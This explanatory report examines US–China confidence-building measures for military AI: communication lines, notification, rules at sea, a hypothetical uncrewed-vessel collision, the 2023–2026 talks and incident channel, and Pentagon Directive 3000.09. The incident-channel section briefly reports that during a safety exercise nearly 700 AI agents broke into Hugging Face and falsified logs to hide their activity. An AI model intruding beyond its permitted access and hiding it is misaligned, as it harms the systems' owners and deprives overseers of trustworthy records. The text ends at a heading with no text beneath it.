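# Confidence-building measures between the United States and China on military AI: what has been tried and what such measures can achieve

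## What confidence-building measures are and what they are meant to prevent in military AI

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps rival states take to avoid misreading each other's military activity. A government may open a direct line to its rival's capital, announce a large exercise in advance, publish a policy on how its forces use a weapon, or agree on how far apart warships should pass. None of these measures requires either side to give up weapons. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, announce them and let others observe. The practice is older than the term, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963.

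Researchers now propose the same tools for military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, command or the control of weapons. The United States and China are the most important pair because both have nuclear weapons and are quickly putting AI into their forces. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an American national-security magazine, classed the channel as a confidence-building measure because it does not restrict either country's AI or change the balance of power, and has no enforcement or verification.

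Arms control is a more demanding alternative to confidence-building measures. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines it as agreement to forgo researching, building, fielding or using certain weapons. Such agreements usually need some way to detect violations, which is hard with AI because the same software has civilian and military uses, and photographs of a drone don't reveal its code. Usage varies, and *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) follows a typology that counts arms control as one kind of confidence-building measure. The narrower sense, which excludes arms control, is more useful for the US–China case because neither government has shown much appetite for limits on what it may build.

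### Five types of measure

Puscas sorts measures into transparency, cooperation and constraint, while a United Nations repository uses five categories. For military AI, it helps to sort them by the failure each one addresses.

| Measure | What it does | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Communication line | Gives officials a known contact and someone to answer | Silence in a crisis, which each side fills with guesses |
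| Notification | Warns the rival of a test, exercise or deployment | Surprise, when routine activity looks like preparation for attack |
| Information exchange | Shares policies, definitions or test procedures | False beliefs about what the rival's systems can do and how it uses them |
| Rules of behaviour | Sets distances, signals and forbidden manoeuvres | Dangerous encounters, and doubt about what a manoeuvre means |
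| Declaration of restraint | States that a force will not do a certain thing | Fear of the worst case, such as a machine with authority to launch |

Declarations of restraint are the confidence-building measures closest to arms control. The leading example is the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement limits a use of AI, at least on paper, but it is still a confidence-building measure because each government keeps whatever systems it has and neither can verify the other's compliance.

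### How military AI can mislead a rival

Decision support is the military use of AI that has spread fastest. Software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts options, and a person decides. American commanders insist on this division, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Speed makes the division harder to maintain. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and the Pentagon's targeting programme, Project Maven, now cites a pace of 5,000 in a single day, as another article in War on the Rocks reported. That averages one every 17 seconds. Many people can share the work, so this pace does not prove that nobody checks, but it leaves little time to question each one.

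People also tend to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. In spring 2026, a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo brought armed American personnel close to boarding a Chinese vessel, according to unnamed sources cited by CNN and relayed in Ynetnews's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

The same weakness is more dangerous in early warning. Machine learning needs examples, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to learn from. CNAS adds that older warning systems without AI already have a history of false alarms. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University warns that AI that searches sensor data for missiles and submarines might one day find enough of them to make a disarming first strike look possible, and that the weaker side could then feel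 it must use its weapons or lose them. This could happen even if the search does not work, as long as the weaker side believes it does, and a rival's capability is easy to overestimate when it lies in software. Romansky similarly notes that secrecy and opaque models leave governments guessing about both capabilities and intentions. But CNAS allows that AI-assisted intelligence might make military power easier to judge.

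The typical error with autonomous vehicles is to mistake an accident for a deliberate act. Some of these vehicles are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human action, but many only carry sensors. If one of them fires on or runs into a foreign ship, the other government cannot tell whether anyone intended it. The same doubt arises with crewed ships, but a crew can answer the radio. CNAS wrote in 2021 that no AI could follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Language models have since become much better at following such instructions, but the problem remains because a vessel that has lost its radio link still acts on orders written before the crisis began, and nobody can call it back.

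Uncrewed vehicles are becoming common in the waters where the US and Chinese navies meet. The US Navy expects to have more than 30 medium uncrewed vessels by 2030, up from about four in April 2026, according to Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026).

In cyber operations, spying and preparation for attack can look alike to the defender, since both begin with an intruder in the network. An AI agent that spread further than its operators intended would look like a deliberate escalation. Qi warns that forged audio, video or data could also reach leaders through systems they trust. Chinese procurement documents show the People's Liberation Army testing AI for cyber defence, disinformation with faked media, ship tracking and uncrewed combat vehicles, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

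Some of the danger does not involve a mistake. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) describes five routes to conflict, the first of which is that improvements in Chinese capabilities add up to a real military edge. Better communication would not reduce that edge if both sides judged it correctly.

### The security dilemma and the pressure to race

A security dilemma exists when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the second responds in kind and the first ends up no safer. Uncrewed vessels create this problem for the United States and China because each country's fleet gives the other a reason to enlarge its own. American commanders want swarms of uncrewed boats to hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, but to China these boats are a force that can come close to its coast without risking American lives. China has shown a large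 uncrewed warship of its own, the Orca, and an American consultancy now warns that China is moving towards vessels beyond anything the United States has deployed, according to The Maritime Executive's *The Race Is On to Bring Unmanned Combatants to Life*.

Arms-race pressure is a narrower concept. It is the incentive to field a capability sooner, or with less testing, for fear that the rival will have it first. A 2021 CNAS paper called talk of an AI arms race overblown and described something closer to the routine adoption of new technology. It warned, however, that each military might cut its testing short because it expected the other to do so, making that expectation self-fulfilling.

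American policy has since given more reason for that worry. In a January 2026 memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning software that does not quite do what its users intend. He also said the department now counts barriers in test and evaluation as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Beijing says it does not seek an AI arms race, though Qi doubts either side is willing to look weak.

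Qi also thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term, because both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour, not just to defend what they have. If that is right, it limits what reassurance can achieve, because reassurance is much less useful with a government seeking an advantage than with one acting out of fear.

### A collision at sea

Suppose that an American uncrewed vessel is patrolling near a disputed shoal in the South China Sea and a Chinese frigate is following it. The setting is ordinary. gCaptain's *China Sends Naval Forces to Monitor US Warship Near Disputed Shoal* (2026) reported that China's military said in October 2026 that it had sent forces to watch a US warship near such a shoal. The vessel might resemble the Seahawk, a 42-metre craft that this autumn became the first uncrewed surface vessel to deploy with an American carrier group, according to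 The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*. A malfunction is also plausible. In a 2025 test off California, one drone boat hit a stalled one and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge, cited in Dawn, blamed software failures and human error.

In one hypothetical incident, a vessel's software misjudges a frigate's turn, and the vessel rams the frigate and injures two sailors, though nobody ordered the collision. The example would work the same way if the two ships' nationalities were reversed.

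In the first case, with no measure in place, the frigate's captain knows after a minute that an American vessel has hit the ship and has no crew to hail. The captain cannot tell whether someone in a control room was steering it, whether it carries explosives, or whether a second one is coming. Firing on it is tempting because that would kill nobody. The American operator sees the vessel's speed drop to zero and may have a camera picture. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, the Seahawk's maker says the vessel can switch to another communications path if the main link fails. The operator does not know the cause of the collision either, and may well suspect that the frigate cut across the bow on purpose.

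After an hour, the Chinese fleet command has a radar track, video and an injury report. This evidence is consistent with a deliberate order, a fault, or a third party taking over the controls. The Americans have partial data that suggest a fault, but the full log is aboard a vessel now floating beside a Chinese warship. Washington fears losing the vessel and sends a destroyer. Beijing sees the destroyer before it receives any explanation.

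After a day, American engineers are fairly sure that the software failed, and Washington says so. Beijing has little reason to believe it, because a government that had ordered the ramming would be just as likely to say the same. If Chinese leaders started at even odds between an order and an accident, the statement would leave those odds unchanged. But if Washington at once halted every similar vessel in the region, and an innocent government were four times as likely to do this as a guilty one, the odds would move to four to one in favour of an accident. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a confidence-building measure has to supply evidence that an innocent government is more likely to give than a guilty one.

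A communication line doesn't help in the first minute, but within the hour an American officer can use it to say that one vessel has failed and the others have stopped. Chinese radar can confirm that they have stopped. Qi proposes that such a channel leave blame aside and establish only whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", using a short template for the time window, the signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain the problem. By the next day, the two sides can use the line to arrange the vessel's return. The line fails if nobody answers, and either side can use it to give false information.

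Notification gives the other side information before a collision. If Washington had announced that a self-steering vessel would be in the area that week, the captain of the ship it hit would know in the first minute that a fault was a serious possibility, and fleet command could match the vessel to the notice within the hour. A day later, the notice would add little. Notification can also be misused, since a state that wanted to ram a ship could give notice first and blame the software afterwards.

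Information exchange doesn't help the crew on the bridge during an encounter. After an hour, though, Chinese specialists who have read an American account of how these vessels avoid collisions can compare it with the radar track and check whether the vessel failed to make a turn it should have made. After a day, the Americans could hand over part of the vessel's log, which the Chinese could check against the same account. But the account also shows a rival how to box the vessel in, and CNAS notes that sharing good test methods may help an adversary field more reliable weapons.

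Rules of behaviour help most in the first minute of an incident because they work without any message being sent. CNAS suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972, and also discusses markings that show a vessel's degree of autonomy and a rule that such systems never fire first. A minimum distance might have prevented the collision. If it happens anyway, the captain sees the markings, expects the vessel not to fire first and has a reason to hold fire. An hour later, the track shows who broke the distance rule. The main attraction of this approach is that outsiders can observe a system's movements even though they cannot see its code. A day later, the complaint goes to a scheduled consultation. Such rules last only while both sides gain from keeping them. In the First World War, submarines could not obey the old law on stopping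 merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and navies stopped following it.

A declaration of restraint gives the other side fewer possibilities to fear. If Washington has said that none of its vessels fires without a human order, the captain has some reason in the first minute to expect no missile, and an hour later leaders in Beijing have one less worst case to plan for. By the next day they can compare American conduct with the declaration. If Washington had declared the shoal off limits to autonomous vessels, finding one there would look like a second fault or bad faith. Since nobody outside can inspect the software, the declaration is only about as credible as the government that made it.

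All five measures act on what the two governments believe about the collision. Their effect on the race is less direct and could go either way. A navy that learned its rival also tests each vessel for a year might be less afraid to wait, while one that learned it was behind would hurry. A channel that made accidents easier to survive might even make both sides more willing to risk them. Whether confidence-building measures reduce misperception between the United States and China is therefore a separate question from whether they reduce the pressure on each to field military AI before it is ready, and each question needs its own evidence.

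## Official talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to December 2026

The American and Chinese governments seldom issue joint texts on AI. After a meeting, each publishes its own summary, or readout, and the two readouts are the closest thing to a record of what the leaders agreed. A commitment that appears in both is firmer than one that appears in a single readout, because neither government can easily disown it. From November 2023 to early December 2026, only one meeting, in Lima in 2024, produced commitments on military AI that appear in both readouts.

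### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, when relations were beginning to recover. China had broken off most military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A few days before the summit, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the presidents were ready to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government's official summary of the meeting contained such a pledge. The White House's summary said the leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. The Chinese summary listed a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results but did not tie it to risk, which left Beijing room to raise other subjects, above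 all American limits on the sale of advanced chips.

The presidents also agreed to restore military contacts, including calls between the commanders responsible for the western Pacific, and those contacts resumed over the following year. The AI talks took six months to arrange.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American team. Beijing instead chose a diplomat who managed relations with America, Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His team included officials from agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

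Before the talks, American officials told reporters that their policies for protecting technology were not open to negotiation. Chief among these were the export controls on chips, which were China's main complaint. The White House said in its readout that it had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules. Both governments called the exchange constructive, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for another.

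When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments again discussed holding a second round of talks, but it never took place. The agendas were probably much of the reason, since each side had come to the first round to raise a subject that the other considered closed or took as an accusation. Time also ran short, because the American election that November brought in an administration with no stake in Biden's channel.

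The most definite result of the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner. This time both governments published the commitments in closely matching terms.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima agreement. The talks may have helped, but Washington had wanted the pledge before they began. On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match an American, British and French commitment to leave nuclear decisions to people.

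The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software may still read the sensors, judge whether an attack is under way and draft the options. These tasks are part of nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. A president could therefore order a launch because of an AI system's false alarm without breaking the commitment. The United States already had a policy of human control, so the statement required no change to it. China's arrangements are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the statement changed them.

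### The gap of 2025

Nothing followed on AI for a year and a half. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two countries entered a trade war that raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100% (WBJB, *Trump rolls out the red carpet for Xi as high-stakes summit begins*, 2026). The governments held no formal discussion of AI risks between the Geneva talks and the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

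Military contact increased first. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and a day later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Kuala Lumpur. Hegseth then wrote on X that the two had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" any problems and that more meetings would follow, according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. His post did not name a channel or mention AI.

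The two militaries had agreed on much the same thing five years earlier. In October 2020 they held the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group, by video over two days. They agreed on the importance of "mechanisms for timely communication during a crisis", according to a press release carried by Defense-Aerospace. The relevant commands took part, including U.S. Indo-Pacific Command and China's Southern Theater Command, whose area includes the South China Sea. Agreeing in principle was evidently the easier part, which is a reason for caution about the military promise of September 2026.

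### Beijing in May and New York in September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He took Hegseth with him, and Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) notes that no American president had brought a Pentagon chief to Beijing since the countries normalised relations in the 1970s. (The two militaries also held one of their regular maritime safety meetings, in Hawaii, later that month.)

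China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, the same result it had announced after Woodside. It gave no scope, agenda or format. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (a term that includes criminals and terrorists). Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider aim when he called for a "race to the top" on safety.

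The two accounts are compatible, but they do not describe the same agreement. Beijing announced a dialogue without stating its subject, while Washington said the subject was the spread of AI to third parties. Both governments can oppose that spread without discussing how their own armed forces use AI.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. On 20 September he and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The meeting was mostly about trade. The Chinese account of the AI discussion, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is a single sentence confirming that it took place. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent had suggested a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI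 incidents, that the talks did not cover chip export controls, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

China's Commerce Ministry later described the New York meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva meeting was held under the foreign ministry, so the AI talks had moved from diplomats to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

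### What the Washington summit produced

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Expectations for progress on AI were low. On the morning of the main talks, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. The following night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included two new arrangements on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant sentences.

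China's list came out a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list closely matches the American text on both arrangements and adds a third item, a memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes a similar but more loosely worded promise to both governments.

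| Result | American account | Chinese account | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" | New York talks counted as the first exchange; unclear whether the November round took place |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Agreed in September; officials had not described it as running by mid-November |
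| Military memorandum | Faster work on crisis communications, according to CBS News | Militaries to conclude it "as soon as possible" | Unclear whether signed |

The White House and Xinhua accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for all AI. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Xinhua lists no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. A smaller difference is that the White House wrote "by November", which would also have allowed an October meeting, while Xinhua wrote "in November".

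Each government also publicised points that the other did not stress. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. He was probably referring to the chip controls, which Washington had excluded from the talks in New York. Trump pressed for arms control negotiations between the United States, Russia and China, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints much of the White House fact sheet. The eight Chinese points include nothing similar.

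Neither the dialogue nor the military memorandum explicitly covers military AI. The dialogue is to cover the "risks and benefits" of AI, with no mention of armed forces, and AI is not among the stated subjects of the memorandum, which is to cover crises. The Chinese list also does not repeat the Lima statement. Officials could still discuss drones or targeting software under either heading, but the published wording does not require them to.

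### Whether the dialogue has met

By China's count, the dialogue has held one round, in New York, a few days before the presidents formally announced it. The timing of the second round is less clear. The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in mid-November. But Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, was published on 24 November, five days after that meeting, and still gave the next round as due in November.

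The Taiwanese daily UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants, partly online and partly in person. This report is the only source for the date, and it is unclear whether the session went ahead.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Testing before release is mainly a matter for the companies that build the models. Militaries could adopt the methods, and the phrase about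 human judgment could apply to them, but a session on this agenda could succeed without addressing weapons.

American specialists had modest expectations for the talks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still saw some value in talking as a confidence-building measure.

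### The incident channel

Bessent proposed the channel on 20 September and the presidents had accepted it by the end of that week. This was fast for a measure of this kind, partly because they settled so little. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The September texts set no threshold for using it, though Bessent's November speech referred to serious incidents and UDN likewise describes a channel for major emergencies.

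The experts who spoke to VOA had different thresholds for notification in mind. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Something similar had already happened during a safety exercise, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion that did no damage would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

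In Chan's hospital example, an American company's agent strays into a Chinese hospital's network and disables it. The company has to notice and tell Washington, which is why Triolo says both governments first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. An official must then judge whether the event meets whatever threshold the two governments have agreed on. After that, someone who understands the fault has to reach a person in Beijing who can pass the explanation to the hospital's engineers. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions or new regulators could house the technical staff. The September announcements do not assign any of these jobs.

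The channel would be less useful for deliberate acts than for accidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. After an accident, both governments want the facts known, at least up to a point. After a suspected attack, a denial without evidence would do little to convince the other side, and sharing the logs that might support it could also reveal how the systems work. Triolo observed that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

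Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both countries' leaders quickly. This channel may not be the way to do that, because the talks that produced it dealt with trade and commercial AI, and the reporting chain Triolo describes starts with companies. A navy that lost control of an uncrewed vessel would learn of the fault from its own operators and might prefer not to tell a civilian office. The two governments could fix this by naming military contacts for the channel, but they have not announced that they will.

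In late November there was still no evidence that the channel was working. On 10 November Bessent described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and Caixin used similar words two weeks later. Neither gave an opening date or named the offices at each end, and there is no public account of anyone using it.

### The memorandum on military crisis communication

Of the September results, the planned memorandum between the two militaries is the most relevant to the situations that worry naval planners. Xinhua reported that they agreed to "conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible". The sentence appears outside the eight numbered results, next to a promise to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemembers.

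"Conclude" means that the two sides still had to finish the text, sign it, or both. They have not published a draft, so basic terms are unknown, including which commands would talk to each other and how quickly they must answer a call. The answering time may matter most, because in a collision like the one imagined earlier, a line helps only if somebody picks up within the hour. A memorandum that listed telephone numbers but let each side decide whether to answer would add little to the agreements in principle of 2020 and 2025.

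The word "prevention" could cover more than telephone calls, such as advance notice of exercises or a rule for recovering a disabled uncrewed vessel. It could also mean only scheduled meetings. Either way, the memorandum would help with AI accidents, because an officer does not need a line reserved for AI to report a software failure. But having a line would not by itself make the other side believe the report.

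It is unclear whether the two militaries have signed it. Neither Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Chinese one mentions a signature. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (2026) on the day of that meeting that working teams on both sides should now strengthen communication to make sure the understandings from Beijing and Washington are put into practice.

### Shenzhen: two accounts of one conversation

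Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The broadest reported promise on military AI comes from Bessent's account of this meeting. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a third version from him: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

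The Chinese account is much more general. According to a Xinhua report relayed by Global Times, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This remark does not mention armed forces, and it is a proposal to Trump, whereas Bessent described a settled agreement between the two leaders. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* states that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

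Two explanations could reconcile these accounts. The presidents may have discussed military AI in terms close to Bessent's, and Beijing may have chosen to publish only the general principle. Or Xi may have made the general remark, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may have given it a military meaning afterwards. The public evidence does not show which is right, but Bessent's three versions differ in scope, as they might if he was paraphrasing a conversation without an agreed text. Trump gave a different account, saying that both leaders want AI regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

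Even if Bessent reported the conversation accurately, the lack of a Chinese text limits what the agreement can do. A declaration of restraint has to reach the officers who must obey it. A Chinese commander who reads Chinese official statements would learn that AI should stay under human control, but not that Xi had promised Washington anything about military operations. The Lima statement was much narrower, but each government told its own officials about it in its published record.

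### What the Shenzhen agreement leaves undefined

Bessent's wording would need a good deal of work before either military could apply it:

- A human can be "involved" by approving each strike, by approving a list of a thousand targets in the morning, or by sitting near a switch that stops the system. These arrangements give people very different amounts of control.
- "Major" has no agreed threshold. An invasion would qualify, and an uncrewed boat that rammed a frigate probably would not, although a crisis could start with exactly that kind of minor event.
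- Bessent spoke of decisions that SI makes, which may leave out software that only recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.
- Both navies have ships with guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may not react in time. A strict reading of "any military decisions" would rule that out, while the version about "major military actions" would probably allow it.
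- An AI agent that enters a foreign military network may or may not count as taking a military action.
- "SI" itself is uncertain in a promise between these two governments. American documents use it for AI in general. A reader in Beijing could take "super intelligence" to mean only machines beyond human ability, in which case the promise might cover very little that either side now has in service.

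Neither government has said whether the promise binds its successors, whether its armed forces have received orders to follow it, or how one side would raise a suspected breach with the other. AsiaOne mentions "other safeguards" alongside human involvement but does not describe them.

The presidents should soon have another chance to put an agreement in writing. They expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is the first priority for that meeting because the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce are still unresolved.

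## What each government has published or signed about its military AI

A government can tell a rival something about its military AI without a bilateral deal, either by publishing its own rules or by signing a multilateral text. Both options remained open in 2025, when Washington and Beijing held no formal talks on AI. The United States has published far more than China, mostly as orders to its own officials, while China has mostly published advice to states in general. The American public record became less complete in 2026, because the Pentagon did not release some important new documents and the White House cancelled others.

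### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest revision dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires them to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

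The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects its own targets without further input from an operator. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if the operator chooses a particular enemy flotilla and the weapon finds the ships in it. If the operator specifies only a type of ship, the weapon is autonomous, because software decides which ships of that type to attack.

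Suppose the US Navy wants an uncrewed boat that hunts a certain type of ship on its own. Before formal development starts, three senior people must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the boat will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or ask an operator. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to fool the boat. Before the boat enters service, officials review it again using test results, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. If the software, the mission or the expected enemy countermeasures change enough, the boat must go through the process again.

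A Chinese officer who has read the directive knows that an armed American boat is supposed to stop attacking if it is outside its assigned area, and so has one reason to treat an attack there as a malfunction.

But a lot of military AI does not need review by the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against incoming missiles and drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply at all to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon. If the uncrewed vessel in the collision imagined earlier were unarmed, it would fall outside the directive but could still set off the same crisis. Much of the software that recommends targets probably falls outside it too. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington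 think tank CSIS, considers treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

The Pentagon also does not publish the results of its reviews. Officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Little had changed by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders can therefore study the procedure in detail but cannot tell how many weapons, if any, the three officials have approved.

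### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ties the update to a general policy of adopting AI faster, but also calls for reliable, controllable AI and respect for the chain of command.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks a rushed update would pose to American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to offset those risks if it shortened testing or left operators less room to exercise judgment. A Senate panel also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Rules in a statute would be harder for an administration to drop than a directive.

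The 90 days ended on 3 September. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. Foreign planners therefore have a detailed text from 2023 that may no longer describe American policy. Yearly reviews could help them if the Pentagon publishes each new version, but otherwise they will trust the 2023 text a little less each year.

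American officials have added to the confusion by describing the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this, and it allows weapons that choose their own targets after a person switches them on.

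Meanwhile the Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets is moving the other way. Commanders approved a revised version in April 2026 but did not release it. Bloomberg reporters read it and found that it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also leaves open the possibility that the speed of future wars will require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well be true today, since the passage is about the future, but the only public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018. A Chinese analyst therefore has to infer American policy from an ageing directive, official statements that don't match it and a news report about a document that outsiders can't check.

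### The Pentagon's AI principles and an audit

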